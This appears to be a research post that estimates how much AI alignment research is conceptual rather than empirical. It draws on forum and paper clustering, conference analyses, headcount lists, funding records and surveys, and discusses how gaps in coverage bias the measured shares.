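The 2,138 posts and 707 papers add up to 2,845 articles, 356 fewer than the reported total. Kirchner and colleagues don't explain the difference. If the foundations count and the smaller total are both correct, foundations would make up 35% of the articles instead of 31%.

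A larger uncertainty is which clusters to count as conceptual. Kirchner and colleagues call three of the five theoretical: foundations, value alignment and governance. Foundations and value alignment make up 52% of the articles, or 64% with governance. The clusters also group articles by subject, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that articles in the same cluster needn't share a methodology, so an experiment on how to learn human preferences could easily be placed in value alignment.

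These figures cannot be compared with the 8% of outputs in the Theory section of the 2025 shallow review to show a decline. The 2022 figures cover all years up to March 2022 and are based largely on forum posts, while the review covers one year and draws much more on papers.

### Theory on the forum, experiments on arXiv

Articles from the three theoretical clusters tended to be on the Alignment Forum, while articles on agent and tool alignment tended to be on arXiv. Someone who counted only forum posts in those years would therefore have seen a more theoretical field than someone who counted only papers. Kirchner and colleagues show the proportions in a chart but don't give the numbers.

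The method may exaggerate the split somewhat, because SPECTER was built for abstracts and the opening paragraphs of a blog post read differently. But style is unlikely to explain all of the distance between the clusters, because they also differ in who wrote the work. The top authors in agent alignment include Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, who are known for work on robot learning, and the foundations list is full of people who did mathematical work at or around MIRI.

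Forum posts also tended to have fewer authors than papers. Most had one and nearly all had fewer than five, while some arXiv papers had more than 60. Part of this gap arose because the forum didn't let all users list co-authors until 2019. Even so, if theorists mostly write alone and experimenters mostly write in teams, theory's share of articles will be larger than its share of people.

### Five people and almost half a cluster

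Stuart Armstrong wrote or co-wrote 154 of the 988 foundations articles. Scott Garrabrant had 95, Abram Demski 94, John Wentworth 57, and a writer who used the name Diffractor 44. These add up to 444, or 45% of the cluster. The number of separate articles may be lower, because an article by two of the five would be counted twice.

No other cluster depended so heavily on its leading authors. In tool alignment, the top five accounted for at most 13%.

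Kirchner and colleagues also measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It compares every pair of researchers and averages the gap between their article counts:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of articles by researcher i, n is the number of researchers and x̄ is the average number of articles per researcher. G is 0 if everyone writes the same amount and approaches 1 if one person in a large group writes everything. G was highest for foundations.

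This makes the series sensitive to individual authors' posting habits. Without those 444 articles, foundations would have made up about 20% of the collection instead of 31%. That could have happened without anyone changing their mind about theory, for example if Armstrong had taken a job that left no time for posting, or if Garrabrant had saved up a year's short posts for one long paper. A fall in foundations posts is therefore weak evidence about the field until someone checks who stopped writing.

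### The decline that never happened

When Kirchner and colleagues plotted their collected articles by year, the number of arXiv papers fell sharply after 2019, while forum posts kept increasing. A reader who took the chart at face value would have concluded that alignment researchers were giving up on papers. Since applied work was mostly on arXiv, the reader would also have concluded that the field was turning toward theory, the opposite of what people in it were reporting.

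The team suspected that their collection was incomplete. Their main bibliography dated from 2020 and they had added later papers by hand, so recent work was much more likely to be missing.

To find it, the team trained a classifier, a program that scores how much a paper resembles known alignment research. The positive examples were the 707 alignment papers, and the negative examples were 1,679 papers that those papers cited but that weren't in the alignment collection. The team trained the classifier on 80% of each group and tested it on the rest.

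The classifier had an AUC of 0.75, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen alignment paper above a randomly chosen paper cited by alignment researchers about three times in four. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. The test was fairly hard because the cited papers are often close to alignment in subject. The classifier easily rejected 1,000 papers on quantum physics.

The team then scored papers from arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept those that scored above 75%, a cutoff unrelated to the AUC of 0.75. They chose the cutoff by looking at how forum posts scored and by inspecting individual papers. 4,621 papers passed, more than six times as many as the team had started with. With these included, the arXiv count rose about as fast as the forum's.

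The correction shows convincingly that the original list was incomplete. It is less reliable as a count of alignment papers, because Kirchner and colleagues don't report how many of the 4,621 were about alignment. The classifier is imperfect and most papers in that section of arXiv are about something else, so many of the matches could be false.

The missing papers also affect the 31% share for foundations, because the cluster sizes come from the original collection. The team checked that the clusters stayed distinct on the map after adding the new papers, but gave no new sizes. If all 4,621 added papers were relevant and none belonged to foundations, its share would fall to about 13%. The corrected figure is probably between 13% and 31%.

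This leaves little to say about the trend. Kirchner and colleagues charted each cluster's share by year and concluded from the dates that foundations research was the field's historical origin. That implies a larger share in the early years, but they published no yearly figures. From 2020 on, the last years in the chart, their collection was also missing more applied work than in earlier years, so any fall in the foundations share in those years was probably steeper than the original data show.

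### The forum after ChatGPT

Kirchner and colleagues planned regular updates, but nobody seems to have repeated their clustering on later forum posts. The closest later study, *From Paperclips to Bombs* (Harket, 2025), addresses a different question. It compares how people wrote about AI risk on LessWrong in the year before and the year after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, using 884 posts with the site's tags for AI risk and alignment.

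After closely reading a sample of posts, the researchers distinguished two ways of discussing risk. In "abstract" posts, writers reason about future systems that escape human control. "Tangible" posts cover the misuse of existing systems and often cite demonstrations. The researchers wrote 32 example sentences for each type and used a program to measure which set each post resembled more. By this measure, the share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% to 39.5%, but most posts were still abstract a year after ChatGPT came out.

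Three people independently labeled 40 of the posts and then agreed on an answer for each. The program matched 85% of those answers, but with so few posts, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. Random errors would normally make a real shift look smaller. It would be more worrying if the program's accuracy changed over time. At least one of the tangible examples mentions ChatGPT, so posts written after ChatGPT's release may have scored as more tangible partly because they used its name.

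Harket also reports that 94% of authors wrote both abstract and tangible posts, and takes this as evidence that one community shifted its attention. But the collection had 454 authors and fewer than 350 tangible posts, so 94% of all authors can't each have written a tangible post, and the figure presumably covers only some of them. It also doesn't show whether individual authors moved from abstract to tangible posts.

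The shift is consistent with the field becoming more empirical, since tangible posts tended to rely on evidence about real systems. But it doesn't measure research methods, because an essay arguing that terrorists will misuse chatbots would count as tangible even if its author ran no experiment.

### What conference papers show

For papers, the later evidence is better. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to analyze the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They mainly studied whether safety research addresses racial harm, but they also sorted the safety papers by topic. They defined safety research narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems.

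Text analysis found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Over the same years, the share about agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, although the number of those papers changed little, from 6 to about 8. The 2020 share is shaky, because assigning two of the six papers to another topic would have lowered it to 12%.

Silva and Oduro also recorded what kind of evidence each paper used, which comes closer to measuring method. Of the 2,182 safety papers from all six years, 93.8% relied on automated metrics, such as benchmark scores. At most about 6% could therefore have been purely conceptual, assuming the models coded the abstracts correctly. A second language model checked a sample and put 85% of those papers in the same broad topic group as the first model had.

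The mix of empirical topics changed too. Interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while research on attacking, defending and constraining language models grew. Agent foundations' share shrank as many new papers appeared on subjects that had been almost absent from these conferences in 2020.

Many of those papers seem to come from people outside the alignment community. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, an analysis of three large machine-learning conferences, counted how many safety papers were linked to a known safety organization or funder. The number grew from 5 in 2019 to 150 in 2026, but the share fell from 56% (5 of 9) to 16% (150 of 954). The empirical share of all safety papers could therefore rise even if the original alignment researchers changed little about their work.

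### The same papers under different definitions

Text analyses of "alignment" or "safety" can also disagree because they cover different papers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and then a language model to find safety and ethics papers at many of the conferences that Silva and Oduro covered. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled as safety research, but their own method gave only 27% of them that label and put most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning.

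A broad definition brings in a lot of ordinary engineering. For example, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two academic databases for their review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, looking for AI papers with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following citations and kept 383 after reading them. The largest group of papers was about coping with noisy or unusual data.

Their review is still valuable because they classified papers by method. They called a paper applied if its conclusions came from empirical evidence, and theoretical if they came from proofs, philosophical arguments or conceptual frameworks without empirical validation. Newly developed and tested algorithms formed the largest category, and about 10% of papers offered theoretical algorithms with proofs. But they counted literature reviews as theoretical, though many people wouldn't call those conceptual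 research. Their search ended in November 2023, and they left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

Research on narrower subjects can look more theoretical. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) sorted papers by type and found that most either introduced new techniques or proposed ways to think about the problem. Publications began in earnest around 2015 and reviews became more common later, but the paper did not find that technique had replaced theory.

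The way researchers collect papers can determine what they find. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started with four influential papers, gathered 576 others that cited them, and kept 94 of those. All four starting papers are about training models, mostly on human feedback, so a mathematician writing about idealized agents would have little reason to cite them. The sample suits the study's purpose of examining how people who train models think about values, but using it to measure the field's mix of research would greatly understate conceptual work.

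### Has the split between forum and papers lasted?

The conference half of the 2022 pattern still holds. Only 37 of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers, or 1.7%, were mainly about agent foundations. LessWrong's agent foundations tag has about nine posts for every conference paper on the topic, compared with about two for interpretability. The periods differ and the tags are loose, but agent foundations clearly still depends much more on the forum than interpretability does.

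AI control complicates the division because researchers often test control methods on real models, yet Silva and Oduro found just two conference papers mainly about it, compared with hundreds of LessWrong posts. Some of those posts are essays, and some experiments may have appeared only as preprints or at workshops, which Silva and Oduro excluded. Control is also a young agenda, and conferences take months to review papers. Whatever the reason, being on the forum is no longer a good sign that a line of research is theoretical.

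## Do counts of researchers and organizations agree?

Headcounts are a check on counts of posts and papers, since a few prolific authors can't dominate them. In the most detailed list of safety organizations, about 2% of technical researchers were in theory groups in 2025, close to the roughly 1% in the shallow review. The list is misleading for the 2010s because it uses each organization's present size for every year since its founding, which makes early theory look much smaller than it was.

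### The present: two estimates of a small minority

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that technical AI safety research has about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs), twice McAleese's estimate for 2022. He found organizations through web searches, an AI research tool, and data from Ryan Kidd of the training program MATS (formerly SERI MATS), then guessed each one's FTEs from its team page, LinkedIn and published work. A separate list covers about 500 more people in policy, governance and advocacy.

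The rows of the technical table in McAleese's post add up to 629 FTEs. The best figure for 2025 is 604, which leaves out 25 FTEs at three groups he marks as closed. The table's stated total is still 645, probably from before he removed a duplicate entry that a reader had spotted.

Five groups fall under "agent foundations" or "theoretical AI safety research":

| Organization | Founded | FTEs |
|---|---:|---:|
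| MIRI (marked as closed in 2024) | 2000 | 10 |
| CORAL | 2017 | 2 |
| Alignment Research Center | 2021 | 4 |
| Dovetail Research | 2022 | 5 |
| Orthogonal | 2023 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **22** |
| **Total without MIRI** | | **12** |

Theory therefore has 22 of 629 FTEs (3.5%) with the closed groups included and 12 of 604 (2%) without them. MIRI still exists, but McAleese now lists it under advocacy.

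The theory shares are similar to those in *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, although the underlying numbers are not:

| | McAleese's list | Shallow review |
|---|---:|---:|
| Theory FTEs | 12 | 14–73 |
| All technical FTEs | 604 | 1,642–3,372+ |
| Theory's share | 2% | about 1% (0.4% to 4.3%) |
| Share on a wider definition | 4% | 5% |

The wider definition adds work on multi-agent alignment, provably safe AI and Steven Byrnes's brain research. The review's central estimates are more than twice McAleese's for theory and more than three times his for the whole field, partly because the review can count one person under several agendas, while McAleese assigns people to organizations.

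McAleese's figures for the big companies are also low, at 40 FTEs for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI. One reader was surprised by how small the first two were, and another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had counted teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and that he could be missing many staff who sometimes work on safety. Tripling all three figures would lower theory's share from 2% to 1.6%.

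Correcting other omissions would raise the figure for theory. John Wentworth and Abram Demski, two of the best-known theorists, have no row of their own. McAleese lists the Center on Long-Term Risk, which the early catalogs included for its game theory, as a non-technical organization. He also gives each organization a single category, and 190 of the 604 FTEs are in a miscellaneous category that he describes as mostly empirical.

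Suppose that a tenth of those 190 do conceptual work, that the list omits ten independent theorists, and that all five people at the Center on Long-Term Risk count as theorists. Adding all of these people to those who meet the wider definition brings the conceptual share to just under 10%, which is about five times the starting figure but still a small minority.

The theory groups have only 12 people, so small errors matter. McAleese counts five FTEs at Dovetail, Alex Altair's group, but Altair himself put the number at two in 2024. The group may have grown since, or McAleese may have counted part-time members as full-time. McAleese still lists Orthogonal, the group behind QACI, with one FTE, so QACI's absence from the 2025 review may not mean the work had ended.

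### Thirty safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010

McAleese also charted the field's size for every year since 2010. He had no yearly staff numbers, so he assumed that each organization had always been as large as it was in 2025. DeepMind was founded in 2010 and has 30 FTEs on the list, so the chart shows it with 30 safety researchers in its first year.

The total for 2015 consists of the organizations founded by then:

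| Organization | Founded | FTEs credited for 2015 |
|---|---:|---:|
| MIRI | 2000 | 10 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 30 |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 2011 | 1 |
| GoodAI | 2014 | 5 |
| **Total** | | **56** |

MIRI, the only organization in a theory category, has 18% of the total. A reader who had been around in 2015 thought the total was too high and would have guessed that at most 30 people were researching existential risk from AI then. If 10 of those 30 were at MIRI, its share was a third.

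McAleese agreed that the 2015 figure was too high and blamed the assumption that each organization's size had stayed constant. He suggested it might be more realistic to assume, as he had in 2022, that each organization started with one FTE and grew steadily to its latest size. Applied to the 2025 list, this method gives about 25 FTEs in 2015, close to the reader's recollection. MIRI would have between six and seven of them, or 26%.

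Steady growth is also a guess, as McAleese pointed out, because some organizations expand quickly and then level off. But both corrections raise theory's early share, because MIRI was already well established in 2015, while DeepMind's safety team grew mostly after that. Counting both at their full size in the early years adds many more people to the empirical side than to the theoretical one.

The choice of category matters at least as much. McAleese classifies the Future of Humanity Institute as miscellaneous technical research, but in those years it did little technical research and worked mainly on broad strategic questions, which is conceptual work by method. Grouping the institute with MIRI would double the conceptual share for 2015 to 36%, even with DeepMind's 30 people still included.

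### Spending recorded at the time

Better evidence for those years comes from an overview of spending that CEA, the Centre for Effective Altruism, published in February 2017. It covers organizations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent AI. Its author tried to count money in the year when people did the work, not when a donor announced a grant. MIRI was the only non-profit doing technical research, so its share can be compared with the backdated headcount:

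| Year | MIRI's share of backdated FTEs | MIRI's share of technical spending |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2014 | 18% (10 of 56) | 100% ($0.95m of $0.95m) |
| 2015 | 18% (10 of 56) | 70% ($1.65m of $2.35m) |
| 2016 | 9% (10 of 108) | 39% ($1.84m of $4.66m) |

MIRI's spending nearly doubled in two years, but its share of total spending fell by more than half. Theory's share shrank because other research grew faster, even though theorists had more money than before.

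These figures are rough too. For the companies, CEA estimated how much time individual researchers spent on safety and assumed that each researcher cost $300,000 a year. MIRI's share of spending also only approximates theory's share. MIRI's research agenda put little emphasis on deep learning, but some of the academic projects in the rest of the total may also have been theoretical, in which case theory's share in 2016 was above 39%.

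MIRI's share of the money was probably smaller than its share of the people, because companies pay higher salaries. At the end of 2016, MIRI had seven research fellows, and DeepMind had three or four FTEs on technical safety, most of whom had just arrived. OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps 0.5 to 1.5 FTEs each. MIRI had at least half of the researchers in these four groups, though this leaves out academics. The backdated list shows 45 people at DeepMind and OpenAI alone that year.

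Some of the shift between organizations reflects the same people changing jobs. CEA reports that several key researchers left MIRI and other non-profit or academic groups for DeepMind and OpenAI. It doesn't say whether they also changed methods.

### Groups and people missing from the past

McAleese's list has little survivorship bias for recent years, because he kept three groups that had closed. It is much less complete for the 2010s. CEA found more than 50 organizations with explicit AI safety programs in 2016, but only ten on McAleese's technical list date from 2016 or earlier.

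The two counts differ in scope, because CEA's included strategy, ethics and outreach. But many of the organizations CEA counted were universities with small projects funded by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that made a round of AI safety grants in 2015. CEA expected that funding to run out by 2018. Someone compiling a list from team pages in 2025 could easily miss a project that had ended seven years earlier.

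Leaving out academics makes MIRI's early share look too large, and backdating makes it look too small. The spending figures indicate that backdating causes the bigger error. They include the academic projects, which had 26% of technical spending in 2016, and MIRI's share is still about four times what the backdated list implies.

McAleese's estimates for past years have also grown with each version. One reader noticed that his estimate of the number of technical researchers in 2016 rose from fewer than 50 in the 2022 post to more than 100 in the 2025 version. The reader suspected that McAleese kept discovering people who had already been working in the field for years. If that pattern continued, the true total for 2025 would be 50% to 100% higher than his estimate.

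McAleese attributed the rise to including more organizations and dropping the assumption of steady growth. The second change could account for the whole rise, because restoring steady growth gives about 34 FTEs for 2016 even with the longer list. The revision is therefore weak evidence that the present total is far too low, though the total could be too low for other reasons.

If the list is missing people, they are probably mostly empirical researchers. The table runs roughly in order of founding date until its last nine rows, which look like later additions. Those rows contain 60 FTEs, mostly in academic groups and none in the two theory categories. If the true total were 50% to 100% higher and every missing person did empirical work, theory's share would be between 1% and 1.3%.

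A list of organizations can't show whether individuals changed their methods. AI Watch, a public database begun in 2017, comes closer because it records people and the positions they held. By its own account, however, it mostly lacks individual researchers and people who used to work at the main organizations, and many start and end dates are missing. Someone who used it to reconstruct the field of 2015 would find those who stayed more easily than those who left. The missing independent researchers may also be disproportionately theorists, who often write alone.

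The database also includes office managers and other general staff, and its compilers add everyone at an organization if they can't tell who works on safety. Simply counting its entries would therefore overstate the number of researchers at some organizations. It would also miss former staff at others.

### What researchers favor

A survey asking researchers what kind of work they do could avoid much of this guesswork. But the available surveys mostly ask which work respondents consider promising, and each survey's recruitment method affects its results.

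In 2024, AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who rated research directions grouped roughly as in the 2023 shallow review. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop report in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that participants were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, followed by the standard ways of making current models behave. They were less keen on having AI solve the alignment problem, and least keen on theory, including corrigibility and provably safe designs. They also predicted their colleagues' preferences accurately.

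AE Studio recruited almost everyone through a post on LessWrong and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. Theory probably has more support on LessWrong than elsewhere, so recruiting there is unlikely to explain why it ranked last. Respondents also came from several theoretical groups, including FOCAL and the Causal Incentives Working Group. But only about 40% of respondents had been in the field for two years or more. Most had arrived after adamShimi described applied research as dominant, so their answers can't show what earlier researchers preferred or whether anyone changed their mind.

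AE Studio also had no obvious reason to want this result. The company pursues neglected approaches, which Berg and colleagues say would probably fall into the unpopular theory category. They suspect that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quicker, easier to measure and more prestigious, but they warn against concluding that people should stop doing theory. Respondents generally thought that existing research didn't cover the plausible approaches well.

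*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) is a later survey of published experts instead of forum readers. The team invited 515 people, starting with those who had written important papers in each area of AI reliability and security research, and 53 people took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Participants picked the categories they knew and rated the areas within them from 1 to 5 on whether solving the area's problems would greatly reduce severe harm and whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The team multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a score for promise.

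The six areas under "theoretical foundations and provable safety" all finished in the lower half of the 76 with enough ratings:

| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 53 | 3.70 | 3.20 |
| Formal verification | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 |
| Embedded agency | 59 | 3.55 | 3.09 |
| Causal incentives | 71 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
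| Control theory | 72 | 3.09 | 2.60 |

Ten to twelve people rated each of these areas, while only three or four rated the top-ranked one, forecasting new capabilities as models grow. A few more answers could easily change the order at the top. Theory's low rank is somewhat more reliable, because more people rated it and they had chosen theory as an area they knew.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the question's limit of two years and $10 million also puts long-term work at a disadvantage. Embedded agency averaged 3.55 for importance and 3.09 for tractability, both above neutral. Opinions varied more on verifiable architectures than on any other area, so its middling score is an average of strong support and strong skepticism.

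The number of raters is a poor headcount because the team spread its invitations fairly evenly across categories, which gives small areas more weight than they have in the field. At least 12 of the 53 participants, or 23%, chose the theoretical category, many times theory's share of FTEs on McAleese's list. But participants could choose several categories, and some of the six areas, such as control theory, also include experimental work.

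The most recent survey did ask people about their own field of work. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, recruited mainly through a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI:

| Primary area | Respondents | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Technical | 32 | 34% |
| Sociotechnical | 26 | 28% |
| Governance | 25 | 27% |
| Normative | 10 | 11% |

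Someone who proves theorems about AI systems would count as technical and a philosopher of AI ethics as normative, so the normative 11% doesn't measure the share of conceptual researchers. The team also recruited extra people from areas with too few responses, so the proportions partly reflect its efforts to balance the sample.

Bo and colleagues also interviewed 17 of the respondents, five of whom described a shift from theoretical and hypothetical problems toward the ways people and AI systems interact. This resembles the change people describe in alignment, but the interviews were about research with human participants, and those who volunteered were probably already interested in it. The shift they described could leave both technical alignment theory and experiments on models with a smaller share of research.

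None of these surveys asked a representative group of alignment researchers whether their work was conceptual or empirical, and none repeated the question with the same people. A new survey could still recover some of the history by asking longtime researchers what they worked on in 2015 or 2020. It would miss researchers who have since left the field, unless someone tracked them down.

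## What is missing from the records, and which way does that push the answer?

Surveys, catalogs and post archives all leave out some alignment research. An omission changes the measured mix of methods only if it removes a larger share of one kind of work than of the other. Unpublished company research is probably mostly empirical, while private drafts and half-formed ideas are probably more often conceptual. None of these gaps looks big enough to overturn the finding that most recent work is empirical. The gaps matter more for measuring trends, because coverage has changed over the years.

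### How uneven coverage distorts a share

Suppose that a fraction p of one year's research is conceptual. Each conceptual piece has a chance a of entering the record, and each empirical piece has a chance b. The conceptual share that someone would measure from the record is then:

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

A record that misses most of the field can still give the right share of conceptual work if it includes the same fraction of conceptual and empirical work. If the fractions differ, the error is easier to calculate using odds, the number of conceptual pieces for every empirical one. The measured odds equal the true odds multiplied by the fraction of conceptual work included and divided by the fraction of empirical work included. For example, if a record is twice as likely to include a conceptual piece as an empirical one, the measured odds are double the true odds.

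The table gives two invented examples, each with 1,000 pieces of research a year. The first is a forum that experimenters gradually stop using. The second is a catalog whose compilers start searching much more thoroughly for experimental papers.

| Invented figures | Forum, earlier | Forum, later | Catalog, earlier | Catalog, later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Conceptual pieces written | 400 | 200 | 300 | 250 |
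| Chance of entering the record (a) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Conceptual pieces recorded | 360 | 180 | 180 | 150 |
| Empirical pieces written | 600 | 800 | 700 | 750 |
| Chance of entering the record (b) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Empirical pieces recorded | 360 | 240 | 210 | 675 |
| **True conceptual share** | **40%** | **20%** | **30%** | **25%** |
| **Measured conceptual share** | **50%** | **43%** | **46%** | **18%** |

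On the forum, the true share halves, but the measured share falls only from 50% to 43%. In the catalog, the true share falls by five percentage points, but the measured share falls by 28.

### Unpublished company research

AI companies have the models and computing power for experiments, but they don't publish everything they learn. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), a study of 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six universities, notes that companies increasingly keep research findings internal. In *On closed-door AI safety research*, current and former employees of the leading companies report that some safety research is never published, partly because of worries about public relations, and that some is held under long embargoes. The post describes its evidence as limited and anecdotal. Companies may also leave results unpublished because writing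 them up takes time or because some could help people do harm.

Those reasons could apply to arguments as well as experiments, so the direction of the bias has to be inferred from what the companies work on. A former OpenAI employee recalled that most safety work there went unpublished, and that more of it dealt with practical risks such as hate speech and prompt injection than with theoretical ones such as power-seeking. This is one person's view of one company, but the 2025 shallow review's short list of outputs for iterative alignment is consistent with it.

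The review lists about 0.4 outputs per full-time equivalent outside Theory and iterative alignment, using the central estimates. By a rough calculation, if the 500 or more people working on iterative alignment had published at that rate, they would have had about 200 outputs instead of 43, and Theory's share of all outputs would have been 7% instead of 8%.

Some company research is public but easy to undercount. According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, OpenAI's system cards, the reports that accompany its models, are about 60 pages long and contain much of the company's public safety work. A tally of papers and posts counts each card once at most.

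Secrecy has hidden conceptual work too. From late 2018, MIRI, the best-known theoretical group, kept its research private by default, so part of its output is missing from the record. Some of the hidden work may not have been conceptual, since Rob Bensinger's question to adamShimi suggests that MIRI was also interested in software experiments.

AI agents have recently begun to run experiments in large numbers. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five agents work on each of ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An agent proposed a training method, described it in a "mini-paper" before seeing any results, and used it to train a small model for about half an hour. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem, or about 1,500 in all. That is about twice the number of outputs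 in the 2025 review, but a catalog would probably list the project once.

Counting every mini-paper as an output would cut Theory's share from 8% to 3%. Most readers would probably object, because many of these attempts are closer to lab notebook entries than to finished research. The agents also worked only on problems with existing benchmarks, which Chen and colleagues chose partly because success on them is measurable. Anyone comparing 2026 with earlier years will need a rule for counting such work, or a few large automated projects could dominate the count.

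### Private documents and unfinished ideas

Some of the discussion behind public posts takes place in shared documents. The LessWrong question *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs*, from the Alignment Forum's early years, noted that private drafts about AI safety often drew ten times as many comments as a typical post on the forum. Some of the comments on these drafts came from people who almost never took part in public. The person asking had also come across a couple of important unpublished drafts only by accident.

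People gave practical reasons for preferring private drafts. An author could choose the best critics and catch embarrassing mistakes before they became permanent. Employees could speak without seeming to represent an organization. One person said polishing a comment for a public forum took three to five times as long.

A count of posts misses only the comments on a draft that is eventually posted, but it misses a draft that is never posted entirely. The never-posted drafts probably include more conceptual than empirical work, because people can develop an argument from start to finish in a shared document. The evidence for this is weak. Nobody in the discussion said how many of the drafts were conceptual, and habits may have changed since.

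Experimenters also often talk privately. At the event described in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), everything said in person or on the event's platforms was off the record by default. The core topics at these workshops usually include model evaluations, interpretability and robustness, which are mainly empirical. Much of what participants discussed may still be published later as papers.

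Unfinished ideas are harder to find because they may be unwritten, or written up in a way few people can follow. The 2025 compilers acknowledged that they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", so their catalog probably misses more conceptual than empirical work. A researcher with a vague hunch can often run a small experiment and report the result, but stating a vague philosophical idea as a clear question may take years.

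*Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), by the longtime LessWrong writer Wei Dai, gives examples of neglected problems that Dai had tried to make clearer to other people. It opens with philosophical subjects, including decision theory, metaethics (what moral claims mean and whether they can be true) and the nature of philosophy. But one person's list mostly reflects that person's interests, and publishing this one made its problems easier for a catalog to pick up.

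In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Dai considers a counterargument from Paul Christiano that work on a clear problem, such as aligning current models, may build the knowledge needed for a more obscure one, such as aligning far more capable systems. If so, an obscure problem may enter the record only once somebody has found a related experiment. A catalog would then list the experiment but omit the years of thinking behind it.

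Even a large gap of this kind would leave theory in the minority. If the 2025 compilers had found only half the theory outputs and all the others, theory's true share would be about 16%. Theory would make up half the total only if they had missed about ten theory outputs for every one they listed, and had missed no empirical ones.

### Other vocabularies and other languages

Many academics work on the same problems without calling them alignment. The 2025 compilers added the competing term "steerability" to their search, but a keyword search finds only papers that use terms its designers thought of. The machine learning papers they missed are probably mostly empirical, like the conference papers that Silva and Oduro analyzed.

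The gap could be large. The eleven institutions in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* produced 1,178 safety and reliability papers between 2020 and March 2025, almost as many as the roughly 1,300 links in all three shallow reviews. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because "reliability" covers much work that few people would call alignment.

Philosophers, economists and legal scholars also have their own vocabularies, and their missing work would be mostly conceptual. Nobody seems to have counted it. Most of the missing work overall is probably still experimental, but the evidence for this estimate is much better for machine learning than for other disciplines.

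There is no good evidence about which way missing non-English research pushes the answer. Feder (2026) reported in *Physics Today* that about 1% of submissions to arXiv were not in English. If about 1% of alignment research were also not in English, and the 2025 catalog had missed all of that research, Theory's share would be between 8.3% and 9.3%, whatever the missing papers contained.

That 1% may be a poor guide, because researchers who write in Chinese or Japanese may never submit to arXiv. The 2025 shallow review describes China's academic AI safety community as growing but lists no research outputs in its section on Chinese companies. If missing work in other languages made up a fifth of the field, Theory's share could be anywhere from 7% to 27%, though 27% would require all the missing work to be theoretical, which is hard to believe.

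Repositories have also changed their language rules. Since 11 February 2026, arXiv has required a full English version of every paper. Much of the online opposition came from French mathematicians, and several people said they would or might stop using the site. The preprint site SSRN stopped accepting non-English papers on 1 December 2025, even those with an English abstract, according to *Does SSRN accept non-English submissions?*. These rules could bring more translations into English-language searches or drive some authors away.

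### Work that moves to another venue

In 2022, theory was mostly on the Alignment Forum and applied work was mostly on arXiv. A count from either site can therefore change when people switch where they publish, even if their research stays the same.

These counts miss some research because it was published on company blogs, and that research is mainly empirical. Chen and colleagues published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, which a search limited to arXiv would not cover. Judging by their titles, most of the 54 outputs in the 2025 review's company section are experiments or research tools. The compilers found them because they searched more than one venue.

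A new arXiv rule probably affects conceptual work more than experimental work. The computer science section now accepts review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them, but ordinary research papers are unaffected. Moderators previously accepted some reviews and position papers at their discretion. The Decoder reported that the change followed a surge in such papers, many of them AI-generated. An essay arguing for a view about alignment is more likely to count as a position paper than a set of experiments is, so some authors may now post on a forum instead.

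A new journal could bring conceptual work back into counts of papers. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) announced a venue for research that deserves closer scrutiny than a blog post gets but doesn't suit machine-learning conferences. The team argued in a later Alignment Journal post that those conferences put too much weight on short-term capabilities and too little on conceptual understanding. The journal's founders have an interest in making this argument, but adamShimi made a similar complaint in 2021.

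The Alignment Journal editors ask for claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". They welcome experiments that test such claims. They normally reject benchmark papers, evaluations without a theoretical or conceptual advance, and agenda essays with little technical or conceptual content.

By October 2026, the Alignment Journal was open for submissions and its homepage showed four papers under review. Three are mainly theoretical, although one of those also reports experiments, and the fourth reviews the limits of methods for controlling superintelligent AI. Because these papers were chosen to fit a theoretical scope, they are not evidence of the field's overall mix of research.

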